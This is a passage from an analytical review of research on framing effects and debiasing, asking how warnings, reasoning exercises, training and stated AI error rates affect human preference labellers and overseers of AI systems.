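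Septiari and Goedono suggest that even a weak warning worked because auditing has high stakes. Their case file stated that the auditor's firm had a 95% chance of being sued if the accounts were materially wrong. The explanation fits Cheng and Wu's result for involved shoppers. However, a footnote reports similar results from a further test on 30 students without the legal threat. With only 30 people across six groups, the test is weak evidence, but it does not support the explanation based on stakes.

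### Highlighting the words that carry the frame

*A Simple Intervention to Reduce Framing Effects* (Baumer, Polletta and colleagues, 2015) surveyed crowd workers, who are more like labellers, and paid them $0.65 each. The survey asked either whether the world's temperature had been "going up", a phenomenon sometimes called "global warming", or whether it had been "changing", a phenomenon sometimes called "climate change". This is emphasis framing, because the two terms do not mean quite the same thing. Earlier research had found that American Republicans were less likely to believe in "global warming" than in "climate change".

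Half of the respondents first read a short explanation that described frames as ways of organising facts that help define what counts as a problem. It also mentioned that the survey highlighted words that might indicate a framing. Each person saw only one version of the question and did not learn that another existed. The explanation did not give the direction of the bias, state that frames mislead people, or include a request to correct for them. It was therefore milder than either of the auditors' warnings, although it pointed to the exact words.

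Without the explanation, conservatives' average belief was 3.82 out of 7 for "global warming" and 4.59 for "climate change". (The paper attributes the second figure to liberals, apparently by mistake.) With the explanation and highlighting, the averages were 5.31 and 5.36, so the gap fell from 0.77 to 0.05. The effect of highlighting on the framing gap differed significantly between conservatives and liberals (p = 0.01), but the analysis included only 69 conservatives, or about 17 per group.

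Highlighting also raised conservatives' belief above the levels in both groups without it (3.82 and 4.59). If it had only removed the influence of the wording, their answers would probably have fallen between those levels. Baumer and colleagues think the explanation led people to reconsider their views. It may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, or the small groups may have differed by chance. In a labelling project, a message that closes the gap by shifting everyone's ratings changes what the reward model learns.

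The survey also asked how much responsibility the US government should have for addressing the problem. Baumer and colleagues report that highlighting nearly eliminated the framing effect on this question too, but the interaction that would show this was not significant (p = 0.15).

### What people need in order to correct a judgement

*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) describes a law partner who takes an immediate dislike to a young African-American job candidate and later wonders whether his race influenced her. She knows what her impression is but cannot observe how she formed it. Wilson and Brekke (1994) had set out the conditions for correcting such a bias. As restated in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996), people must be aware that a bias has occurred, be motivated to correct it, know its direction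 and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it.

People who are warned about a bias can accept that it exists without believing that it affects them. *The problem of debiasing (2017)* cites research by Pronin and colleagues which found that most people see themselves as less biased than others, known as the bias blind spot. Wilson and colleagues found the same tendency among 408 students who estimated how many doctors their local phone book listed. Most of the students had first copied down a high ID number, which raised their estimates, an effect called anchoring. The researchers warned some of the students about this effect in various ways. The type of warning changed how much students thought the number had influenced other people, but not how much they thought it had influenced themselves. Highlighting may have an advantage here, because it points to the sentence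 the reader is judging.

In a related experiment, Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two to the student who most accurately estimated the number of doctors. The prize did not reduce anchoring, though students competing for it believed that the ID number had influenced them less than it had influenced others. The survey by McKenzie and colleagues suggests that some people may also see no reason to correct for framing.

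To test whether it helps to know the direction of a bias, Wilson and colleagues told some of the 408 students, correctly, that a high ID number would raise their estimates, and told others, falsely, that it would lower them. Students who had seen no ID number estimated 219 doctors on average. Those who learned the correct direction before comparing the number with their answer averaged between 487 and 539, depending on the wording and timing of the warning, and those given the wrong direction averaged 641. The students therefore adjusted in the direction the warning implied, but even with correct warnings, their average estimates were more than twice those of students who had seen no number. This anchoring effect was very large, so people might still be able to correct a modest framing effect.

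None of these warnings gave the size of the bias, and a labelling project probably couldn't either. The effect of a rewording differs between items and between people, so an average would be wrong for most individual judgements. In the audit and climate experiments, people closed most of the gap without being told the size of the bias. Either they guessed it well, or the warnings worked through something other than deliberate correction, such as making people more cautious about the aid in general.

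How finely people can adjust their answers after a warning depends on the format of the task. The students could lower an estimate a little, and the auditors could move part of the way towards the aid, but a labeller who must pick answer A or answer B can only keep the choice or reverse it. Suppose again that two answers are equally good and a flattering description raises A's share of picks from 50% to 60%. To correct the bias, one in six of the people who pick A should switch, but no individual labeller can tell whether to be one of them. If a warning leads one in three to switch, A's share falls to 40%, which is an equally large bias in the opposite direction.

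### Correcting too much

This kind of overcorrection also happens in other tasks. *Econlib's Overcoming bias (2010)* quotes Wilson and Brekke's review of studies that made people aware of a possible bias. Awareness eliminated the bias in some studies, while in others people adjusted too little, too much or not at all. In one example of adjusting too much, people who have recently been thinking about kindness usually judge a stranger as kinder, but when they realise that something arbitrary made them think about it, they often judge the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would.

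A general instruction to be careful can have the same result. Khan, Dang and Mack (2014), in *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments*, asked 130 female students to read a conversation in which a woman mentions her mediocre grades to a man. In one version he asks whether she has thought about getting a tutor, which could seem helpful or condescending. Women with traditional views about gender rated him more favourably than women with egalitarian views. Other participants first read an instruction to be logical, watch for any factor that might bias their answer and adjust for it carefully. The instruction did not mention gender, but in this group the women with traditional views rated him less favourably than those with egalitarian views.

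In another version, the man bluntly suggests that she switch to an easier subject, and participants rated him unfavourably whatever their views. If labelling works the same way, a general instruction would most influence close comparisons, where wrong labels did the most damage to Wu's reward models.

Warnings can also lead people to correct for a bias that is not there. In *The smell of bias*, Stapel, Martin and Schwarz (1998) told some students that the context was biasing their judgement and asked them to correct for it. These students changed their ratings in every condition. Other students, asked to correct only if they felt a bias might be present, did so when its source was obvious but not when it was subtle. Journals later retracted many of Stapel's other papers for fraud, though not this one, so the result needs independent support.

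Some support comes from research on memory. In *Warning against warnings*, Szpitalak and Polczyk studied people who heard a recording and then read a description of it. Some of the descriptions included false details. Earlier studies had found that warning people about false details worsened the memory of those who had not read any. A permanent warning on a labelling page might do similar harm, since it would appear beside every item, including items whose wording is not misleading.

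Neither the auditors nor the climate respondents overcorrected on average, but their samples were too small to rule out a mild reversal. Neither experiment included items with nothing to correct.

### Specific and general warnings

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) compared a specific warning with a general one in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*. They gave 125 students an account of a minibus crash. An early message said the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home, and for four of the five groups, a later message withdrew this claim. People often keep using such a claim after it has been withdrawn, for instance by attributing a slow rescue to the passengers' age.

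One group first read a general warning that the media sometimes release facts without checking them. This worked no better than the retraction alone. Another group read a specific warning that explained how retracted claims continue to influence people and gave two examples. On the six questions where the false claim came up most, this group relied on it 53% to 63% less than people who had never read that it was false. The group wrote just as much and remembered other details just as well, so the warning had not simply made people say less.

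In a second experiment, the researchers combined the specific warning with an alternative to the withdrawn claim. This reduced the influence of the false claim further but did not eliminate it.

These percentages concern false content rather than wording, so they do not apply to framing. The specific warning also included examples, unlike the general one, and these may have mattered more than the description of the effect. Still, the result suggests that a warning to labellers should explain how a particular kind of wording changes ratings and give an example.

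Research on shoppers supports giving practical advice as well. In *Designing Warning Messages for Detecting Biased Online Product Recommendations*, participants had to spot recommendation software that served the seller's interests. A simple warning without advice on how to detect the bias had benefits and drawbacks. However, these shoppers were looking for bias in the software, whereas a labeller has to look for it in their own reaction.

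### Warnings that backfire

Even an informative warning can increase the behaviour it warns against. Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026), in *Warning*, explain this with a simple model. A warning draws attention to an act that people might not otherwise have considered. If the act is usually rewarding and rarely harmful, people who try it mostly have good experiences and give too little weight to the rare harm. The model predicts that a warning will backfire at first when few people would have thought of the act without it, and that people will choose the act more often with experience if the chance of a loss is low. Experiments on risky clicks, danger zones and misinformation supported these predictions.

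People usually don't notice when framing influences them, so they aren't tempted to give in to it, and the model may not apply to most warnings about framing. It could apply when a warning reveals a shortcut. Suppose a labelling guide warns that people tend to favour answers with more bold text. A labeller in a hurry could use bold text to choose quickly, and would seldom be penalised because the better-formatted answer is often a reasonable choice. Nobody seems to have tested this. A project could do so by comparing how strongly bold text predicts the choices of warned and unwarned labellers, both in their first hour and after several days.

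The delay matters because a warning's effect can reverse over time. *Warnings Can Backfire Over Time* reports four studies, including one on cigarettes and another on artificial sweeteners. People saw an advertisement with or without a warning about side effects, and those who saw the warning bought less immediately afterwards. But when delivery was three months away in one study, or the purchase came two weeks after the advertisement in another, people who had seen the warning bought more than those who had not. These warnings were about a product's risks rather than the reader's judgement, so labellers may react differently. But the auditors and climate respondents answered in the same session as the message, so those studies did not test whether a warning in a labeller's training would still work weeks later.

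## Reasoning exercises, outside advice and debiasing training

A warning tells people that wording may mislead them but gives them no further help. Researchers have also tried measures that require more effort, such as writing down arguments, discussing a problem with others or practising for weeks. A labelling project has to pay for the time these measures take. None of the studies below used preference labelling, and most of the research on training concerns biases other than framing.

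### Listing advantages and disadvantages

In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008) gave 102 undergraduates three stories about choosing a medical treatment. Some students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing, while a control group simply chose. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the three stories, but the students who made lists showed none in those two.

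According to *Numbers do not add up*, people are often more willing to choose a risky treatment, such as surgery instead of radiation, when they read about lives saved than when they read about lives lost. In the disease problem, by contrast, reading about lives saved made people avoid the risk.

Making a list may help because it prompts people to supply what the frame leaves out. Someone who reads that 90 out of 100 patients survive an operation, and then has to write down a disadvantage, will probably write that 10 die, and will then have seen both descriptions. This explanation would fit the earlier finding that the framing effect in the disease problem disappeared when one option stated both the lives saved and the lives lost.

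The experiment was small, however. If the students were split evenly into four groups, one for each frame with and without the list, each group had about 25 students. With groups of that size and choices split roughly in half, the 95% confidence interval around a framing gap extends about 28 points either way. Even if the measured gap were zero, the remaining effect could still be as large as the 22-point average for the disease problem.

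### Thinking like a scientist

A broader approach is to encourage analytical thinking. Thomas and Millar (2011), in *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults*, asked people to make a series of imaginary bets. In one version, a person receives $150 and chooses between a sure gain of $270 and a 90% chance of gaining $300. In another, a person receives $450 and chooses between a sure loss of $30 and a 10% chance of losing $300. In both versions, the sure option leaves the person with $420, and the gamble gives a 90% chance of ending with $450 and a 10% chance of ending with $150.

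The first experiment involved 120 students and 120 older adults with an average age of 74. After every four bets, half of the participants solved multiplication problems using numbers like those in the bets, and the other half recalled how much money they had started with. In a second experiment, half of the 272 new participants were told to think like a scientist, using logic, and the other half to think like a gambler, using gut feelings.

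| Participants | Task or instruction | Chose the gamble, gains | Chose the gamble, losses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recall | 33% | 43% | 10 points |
| Students | Multiplication | 45% | 47% | 2 points |
| Older adults | Recall | 32% | 62% | 30 points |
| Older adults | Multiplication | 43% | 46% | 3 points |
| Students | "Gambler" | 43% | 52% | 9 points |
| Students | "Scientist" | 45% | 45% | 0 points |
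| Older adults | "Gambler" | 39% | 53% | 14 points |
| Older adults | "Scientist" | 48% | 47% | −1 point |

The gaps nearly vanished with multiplication or the "scientist" instruction, but neither experiment had a group that made the bets without any extra task or instruction. The comparison conditions may therefore have produced some of the difference by making framing effects worse. Thomas and Millar acknowledge that the recall task may have burdened people's memory. Telling people to trust their gut may have discouraged thinking they would otherwise have done.

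The evidence is weaker for the students, whose gaps were smaller to begin with. *Eliminating Risk Biases in Elderly Decision-Making*, a Tufts University thesis with the same design, reports that the analytical conditions reduced framing effects in older adults but not in younger adults. The published experiments were part of a Tufts thesis project, so the two accounts may not be independent.

It is also unclear whether anyone made better decisions. Each pair of options had the same expected value (the average payoff over many repetitions), so anyone who calculated it would have found a tie. Someone who then picked at random would choose the gamble about half the time in either frame, and the analytical groups came close to this. For a labelling project, random choices would still be better than a consistent bias, because the errors would no longer favour a particular style of answer. But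 labellers have no formula for working out when two answers are equally good.

The instruction to think like a scientist was a general instruction to be careful and did not mention framing. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a similar instruction to be logical reversed the bias instead of removing it. The results may differ partly because the bets gave people something definite to calculate, whereas the students judging a conversation had to guess how far to adjust.

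People took an average of 22 seconds per bet under the "scientist" instruction, a modest increase over the 17 seconds under the "gambler" one. They read the instruction only once, before 48 bets, so its effect seems to have lasted for much of a session of nearly 18 minutes. It is unknown whether the effect would last through a day of labelling. Each participant also saw both gains and losses in the same session, unlike a labeller who sees each item in one wording.

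### A pause is not always enough

In Thomas and Millar's first experiment, framing effects were much smaller with a multiplication task than with a recall task that took about the same time. This suggests that slowing people down is not enough and that what they think about matters more than the interruption, although the recall task may have made framing effects worse.

Asking people how confident they are does not seem to reduce framing effects. In an experiment that used confidence ratings to encourage more effortful thinking, the effects were about as large as in an earlier experiment without the ratings. Participants were also very confident in choices that were inconsistent with one another. Comparing separate experiments could miss a small benefit, but people can rate their confidence without reconsidering the options.

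Asking for reasons may work better. *Framing effects in younger and older adults* (Kim, Goldstein and colleagues, 2005) found that older adults were more susceptible to framing than younger adults under ordinary conditions, but that the two groups did not differ when they had to justify their choices. As Thomas and Millar describe it, the older adults gave their reasons before deciding. The timing may matter, because a reason written after a choice may only defend it. Participants in Wu's experiment readily wrote justifications for replies they had not chosen.

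### Advice, discussion and competing frames

Advice from other people can also supply information that a frame leaves out. The political scientist James Druckman tested this in *Using Credible Advice to Overcome Framing Effects* (2001). Some participants read framing problems, including the disease problem, with neutral labels for the programmes. Others read problems in which one programme was labelled as the Democrats' and the other as the Republicans'. For people who trusted one of the parties, the label served as advice about which programme to choose. This advice reduced some framing effects and eliminated others.

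Outside advice differs from a reasoning exercise because it gives people a new reason to choose an option. A Democrat who picks their party's programme in both frames is consistent, but may not have thought any harder about the disease. The gap between frames would close even if the party had backed the worse programme.

Advice is of limited use in preference labelling. If a project tells its labellers which answer an expert prefers and they follow the expert, their labels add little to the expert's own. Advice on one aspect, such as whether a factual claim is true, would leave labellers more to judge, but it would also introduce the adviser's errors, which could be as systematic as the effect of the wording.

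In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), Druckman tested two further kinds of outside input. Some participants read a problem in one frame and then in the opposite frame. Others discussed a problem before answering, in small groups whose members had read either the same version or different versions. Competing frames and discussion in mixed groups largely eliminated the framing effects, while discussion among people who had read the same version was less reliable.

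Conversation seems to help most when somebody brings in the other description of the same outcome. If everyone has read that a programme will save 200 people, they can discuss it at length without anyone mentioning the 400 who will die. But seeing both versions is not always enough. When McKenzie and colleagues had people answer both versions of a disease problem, one after the other, a gap of 16 points remained.

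Opposite descriptions are easy to provide for equivalence framing. A project could report both that an AI is right 80% of the time and that it is wrong 20% of the time. Emphasis framing has no single opposite, because a reply presented as "thorough" could equally be presented as slow, repetitive or hard to check. Discussion might bring out more of these possibilities, but each minute of discussion among four people takes four times as much labour as a minute of one person working alone.

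### What debiasing training achieves on average

Training aims to change how people judge later problems, so that they don't need an exercise or an adviser each time. The largest synthesis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. In the 41 trials that contributed to the main estimate, training reduced the likelihood of committing a bias, with an average effect of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

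The statistic g is the difference between the trained and untrained averages, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.26 means that the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect. It also means that if half of untrained students fell for a particular bias, about 40% of trained students would. Across the confidence interval, the average trained student does better than 56% to 65% of untrained students.

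Even this modest average may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias from flaws in its conduct or reporting. They also found some risk of publication bias, the tendency for successful trials to be published more often than unsuccessful ones.

The results depended on which bias the training addressed. In a post about the review, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the researchers report that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, but confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, hardly changed. According to the review, the representativeness heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how typical it seems, is also difficult to overcome. Neither the review's abstract nor the post names framing among the biases that responded. The average covers many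 kinds of bias, so it is not an estimate of how much training reduces framing effects.

### Games, videos and risk analysts

Some single-session programmes have had much larger effects. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people play a computer game or watch an instructional video about three biases. The two experiments covered six biases in total, including confirmation bias and anchoring but not framing. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two or more months later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% at both times. The games gave people practice and personalised feedback, which the post about the meta-analysis also identifies as important.

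The anchoring results are less trustworthy than the rest because the questions meant to measure anchoring were poorly correlated with one another. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, consider these results meaningless for that reason.

Short training can help professionals too. *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied most of the national risk analysts in one European country, who forecast threats such as wars and pandemics, and a matched group of master's students. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students before training, and one session reduced it in both groups.

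This seems to conflict with the finding that confirmation bias hardly changes. The type of training may partly explain the conflict. In three of the studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, a game reduced confirmation bias while a video on the same subject did not. An average over lectures, videos and games could hide this difference. For a labelling project, this suggests that having people make judgements and learn where they went wrong is more promising than a presentation about bias. Such training requires items with known answers, which preference labelling often lacks.

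The choice of biases also explains why this research provides little evidence about framing. Korteling and colleagues note that the game studies focused on six biases considered relevant to military intelligence analysis, and framing was not one of them.

### A semester of practice

Longer training can have even larger effects. Bishop, Feltz and Conway, in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students in a one-semester critical thinking course with 284 in other introductory philosophy courses. The course taught five rules, such as ignoring sunk costs (money already spent that cannot be recovered).

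The teacher introduced each rule through an easy case in which most students already followed it. To teach opportunity costs, for instance, the teacher might describe someone who can keep one of three envelopes, finds $5 in the first and takes it without looking in the others. Students agreed that this was a mistake and committed to the rule. For the rest of the semester they practised applying it to harder cases, mixed with cases for other rules, and the teacher reminded them of their commitment when they failed.

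In the tests, students read some facts and a conclusion, then rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). For the first five arguments in the table, a lower rating is better. The last two were sound, and were included to check whether the course had simply made students more sceptical.

| Argument | Trained, end of course | Others, end of course | Trained, 16 months later | Others, 16 months later |
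|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers a cause from a correlation | 2.73 | 4.65 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
| Ignores that extremes tend to be followed by average results | 2.04 | 4.96 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Relies on a sunk cost | 1.41 | 5.55 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Ignores better alternatives | 2.24 | 5.65 | 2.32 | 4.95 |
| Expects chance to even out | 2.15 | 2.66 | 1.86 | 2.52 |
| Sound argument about a cause | 3.97 | 4.24 | 3.68 | 4.17 |
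| Sound argument for an action | 5.88 | 6.12 | 5.57 | 6.27 |

At the end of the course, the effects for the first four arguments ranged from 0.91 to 2.01 standard deviations. The course had no significant effect on the belief that chance evens out, but most students had rejected that argument before the course began. The trained students became much more critical of bad arguments but only slightly more critical of good ones. The warning experiments with auditors and climate respondents lacked this kind of check.

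The paper also reports differences of at least 0.83 standard deviations for the 16-month follow-up, but those figures combine all three rounds of testing. The follow-up ratings alone give differences of about 0.6 to 1.5 standard deviations on the first four arguments, which is still large for training that ended more than a year earlier. However, only 28 trained students and 66 others completed the follow-up, and trained students had become somewhat more sceptical of the sound argument for an action.

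Students also chose their own courses. Bishop and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain such large improvements, since both groups scored similarly at the start. But the students who chose critical thinking may have been more willing to learn, and their quizzes and tests gave them a reason to practise. A labeller may have neither the interest nor the time for a semester-long course.

### Would similar training work for framing?

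Bishop and colleagues deliberately chose biases that arise when people use a poor rule of reasoning, rather than biases that work more like optical illusions. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, framing in the disease problem is somewhat like an illusion, because each additional life seems to matter less than the one before. Teaching people a better rule would not necessarily change that impression.

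Training might still help labellers act on something other than the impression a description gives them. For equivalence framing, they could practise a simple rule, such as "Restate every percentage the other way round", on easy cases before moving to harder ones. A rule for emphasis framing would be much harder to write, because the labeller has to notice that a description has left something out.

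Some evidence comes from training that did address framing. In *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, Borracci, Arribalzaga and colleagues taught 95 medical students and 100 residents about effect size, probability and sampling, and the framing effect fell. These concepts are directly useful to a doctor comparing survival and death rates, but would be less useful to a labeller comparing two answers that differ in tone or formatting, where there may be no numbers to interpret.

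### Whether training lasts and transfers

A debiasing effect is more useful if it lasts and carries over to new tasks. Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested bias at least two weeks after training, or that tested transfer by observing behaviour in a realistic setting different from the training. Only 12 studies qualified. All measured retention, and one also measured transfer. Most of the games used for training still had an effect after 8 to 12 weeks, and playing a game twice sometimes helped more than playing it once.

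Framing appeared in only one of the 12, an experiment by Aczel and others (2015) with 154 participants. It tested two kinds of training. One taught people about biases and how to counter them, and the other taught people to recognise similarities between situations in which the same bias occurs. Four weeks later, neither had produced a significant improvement on framing or any other individual bias. Training in recognising similarities did improve a combined score for four statistical biases. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest lasting effect on framing, but it provides no evidence that one exists.

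People may score better on a later test because they have learned to recognise the kind of question researchers ask, even if their judgement has not improved. In one study in the review, participants who had watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later than immediately after watching it, apparently because they had practised on the first test. The games reduced bias by more than this, so practice does not explain their whole effect. Researchers need an untrained group that takes the same tests to separate the effect of training from the effect of practice.

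After 16 months, the critical thinking study used new questions in the same format, with students reading a statement of facts and a conclusion. The researchers, one of whom had taught the course, still presented the test. The students may therefore have recognised that they should apply the rules. *Debiasing Decisions* offers somewhat stronger evidence because the training's effects extended to problem formats it had not covered, but participants still knew that they were answering researchers' questions.

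Sellier and colleagues ran the best test of transfer, because the students did not know that the test was connected with the training. The students played one of the games from *Debiasing Decisions* and, up to 52 days later, worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Trained students were 19% less likely than untrained ones to choose the inferior solution that fitted their initial hypothesis.

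Korteling and colleagues consider this result marginal and suspect that students had learned a "trick" of looking for evidence against any hypothesis they were testing. They also describe the result as transfer in about 19% of participants, but that figure is a difference between two groups and does not show how many individuals changed. Even if the students had learned only a trick, they used it without a prompt on an unfamiliar problem, where it led to better decisions. This does not show that they had become less biased in general.

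Labellers do the same kind of task repeatedly, so a narrow trick might be enough for them, provided it fits the frames they meet. Someone who has learned to restate "80% correct" as "20% wrong" may still favour an answer because it sounds confident, and training a model on that person's labels could make confident wording more common.

The time that training adds per judgement also depends on how many judgements a labeller makes. One series of debiasing games in the review took 30 or 60 minutes per session. An hour equals five extra seconds on each of 720 choices, so for someone who makes thousands of comparisons, an hour of training would take less time than the slower decisions in Thomas and Millar's second experiment. Training would be the better choice only if it reduced framing effects and kept doing so, which has barely been tested.

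A labelling project could instead spend the time on redesigning the task. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. Of these, 32 tried to change how people think, 62 changed how they encountered the decision, and 6 did both. None compared the two approaches directly. The experiments on changing how people think were also much smaller, averaging 232 participants, less than a tenth of the number needed to detect a halving of a typical framing effect in the disease problem. The review also excluded decisions whose best answer depends on personal preference, which preference labellers are often paid to make.

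## Telling overseers how often an AI is wrong

A sentence telling overseers how often an AI is wrong takes seconds to read, while debiasing training can take hours. The sentence is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output, not to warn people about framing. But its writer also has to choose a frame, and "80% correct" may make the AI sound more trustworthy than "20% wrong".

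Automation bias is older than modern AI. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a study in which 75% of pilots followed a faulty automated checklist, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one. Experience does not reliably prevent this bias. In a later study, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make errors of omission, such as missing a problem the automation had not pointed out.

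### An AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments in which people played clinicians and decided whether tissue samples showed signs of an invented disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells in one of six proportions, from 80% dark to 20% dark. Mostly dark cells meant disease for some participants, and mostly light cells did for the others. Everyone practised first, and the analysis included only people who classified at least five of the last six practice samples correctly.

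In the first phase, participants classified 60 samples, each shown below the AI's recommendation. The AI was right about 50 and wrong about ten, which all had the same proportion of dark cells (40% in the first experiment). None of these ten appeared among the first ten samples, so the AI did not make a bad first impression. In the second phase, the AI was off and participants classified 25 samples alone. Five were of the kind the AI had always got wrong. Another five were new and had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. The first phase measured whether participants followed wrong advice, and the second whether they kept making the AI's mistake without that advice.

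In the first experiment, 175 students all read that the AI offered recommendations to help doctors classify samples. One group also read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", and another read that 80% were correct. Both figures were rounded, since the AI was wrong 16.7% of the time.

| Message | People | Errors on misadvised samples, AI on | Errors on the same kind of sample, AI off | Equal samples classified the AI's way | Average estimate of the AI's error rate |
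|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% | 45% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% | 46% | 35% |
| No accuracy information | 59 | 29% | 19% | 54% | 22% |

### The information and its wording

Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise an AI's error rate, because describing the AI as "20% wrong" reduced errors and describing it as "80% correct" did not. However, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors only than the group given no information, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that the framing mattered.

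The experiment was too small to settle the question. The gap between the wordings was 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to 19 points, based on the published averages and standard deviations. If the true gap is 7 points, a study would need about 620 people across the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting it, and this one had 116.

There is better evidence that the information itself helped. The two informed groups combined had an error rate about 13 percentage points lower than the uninformed group's, with an interval of roughly 2 to 24 points. This evidence is still not entirely secure, because the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.068) when Vicente and Matute analysed all ten misadvised samples together and allowed for which colour meant disease.

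A simple framing effect also does not easily explain the participants' estimates of the AI's error rate. Those who read "80% correct" gave the highest estimate, although the positive wording should have made the AI seem more reliable. Their answers also varied the most, so a few people may have entered the AI's accuracy instead of its error rate. The uninformed group gave the most accurate estimate but still made the most errors, so they apparently noticed how often the AI was wrong but did not use this knowledge to reject its advice.

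People also can't work out from an AI's error rate alone whom to believe when they disagree with it, because that depends on how often they are right themselves. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a person is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In a task with two possible answers, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The person is right and the AI wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. This person should therefore overrule the AI, and will be right in 19 out of 23 disagreements. For someone who is right only 60% of the time, the corresponding figures are 12% and 32%, so this person should defer. Both people would be told that the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and they may not know their own accuracy.

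Vicente and Matute's participants were much more like the first person. In earlier experiments, people working alone on this kind of task made errors at most 6% of the time.

### Other tests of accuracy framing

Other studies also disagree about whether the wording matters. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that people searching for a letter among distracting letters used an automated aid differently when they read "80% correct" rather than "20% incorrect". Kim and Song (2023) compared "80% accuracy", a "20% error rate" and no information in a task about surviving in a desert. People who received either figure trusted the AI less and were less likely to accept its recommendations than people who received no information, but the results did not differ between the two wordings. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the largest difference was also between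 some information and none.

By contrast, Septiari and Goedono found that participants who had not been warned relied much more on the decision aid when its record was worded positively, but their experiment was small.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, put 30 people in a driving simulator. Before each of 16 trips, participants read either the automated system's chance of success or its chance of failure. At a junction, they could follow its suggestion or overrule it. The wording had no significant effect on trust or on how often they followed the suggestion. When the system was right only half the time, people followed it about half the time under either wording. But the wording may have had little chance to make a difference, because each person read both versions repeatedly and participants made the right decision on 98% of trips,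 usually by checking whether a pedestrian was there.

A larger experiment varied the framing of the AI's prediction instead of its accuracy. In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) asked 750 online workers to decide which job candidates to interview. Some saw a candidate's "probability of success" and others saw the matching "probability of failure". The framing did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the candidates' grades and work experience drew attention away from the frame.

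The choice of measure could also explain this result. Participants counted as agreeing with the AI if they invited a candidate with at least a 50% chance of success or turned down one with a lower chance. If the positive wording made every candidate more appealing, people would have agreed with the AI more often about the stronger candidates and less often about the weaker ones, and these changes could have partly cancelled out. The share of candidates invited would have been a better measure. Fewer than half of the workers passed both attention checks, which may also have weakened the manipulation.

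Together, these experiments do not show that "20% wrong" protects overseers better than "80% correct", so there is little reason to use either wording alone instead of giving both figures.

### A general warning that AI can err

Vicente and Matute's other two experiments tested a warning without any figures. All participants read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. The warned groups then read that AI systems are "not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The warning did not mention framing or people's tendency to over-rely on AI.

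The participants were workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They earned about £1.30 for 13 to 14 minutes, in which they made 85 judgements after the practice round. They spent less than ten seconds on each judgement, which makes them more like labellers than the students in the first experiment were. The AI was now always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. The third experiment added a group that received the warning but worked without the AI.

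| Experiment and group | People | Errors on misadvised samples, AI on | Errors on the same kind of sample, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: AI, warned | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| Second: AI, not warned | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| Third: AI, warned | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| Third: AI, not warned | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| Third: no AI in either phase, warned | 78 | 4% | 6% |

(The figures for the second experiment average two subgroups, one whose AI wrongly reported disease and one whose AI wrongly ruled it out. The type of error made no significant difference.)

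The warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment (p = 0.005) but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. The procedures were almost identical, except that participants in the third were also told when the AI was on or off. Both estimates are imprecise, so the two results are compatible. Combining them using the published averages and standard deviations gives a reduction in the error rate of about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16). The warning therefore probably helps somewhat, but less than the second experiment alone suggests.

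Even with the warning, people in the third experiment who had the AI's help made eight times as many errors as people without it on samples where its advice was wrong. The AI did help on samples with 40% dark cells, where its advice was correct. People working alone were wrong on 13% of these, compared with 5% for people who had the AI and were warned, and 3% for those who had it and were not. Over all 60 samples, however, people made errors about 3% of the time without the AI and 6% with it, whether or not they had been warned.

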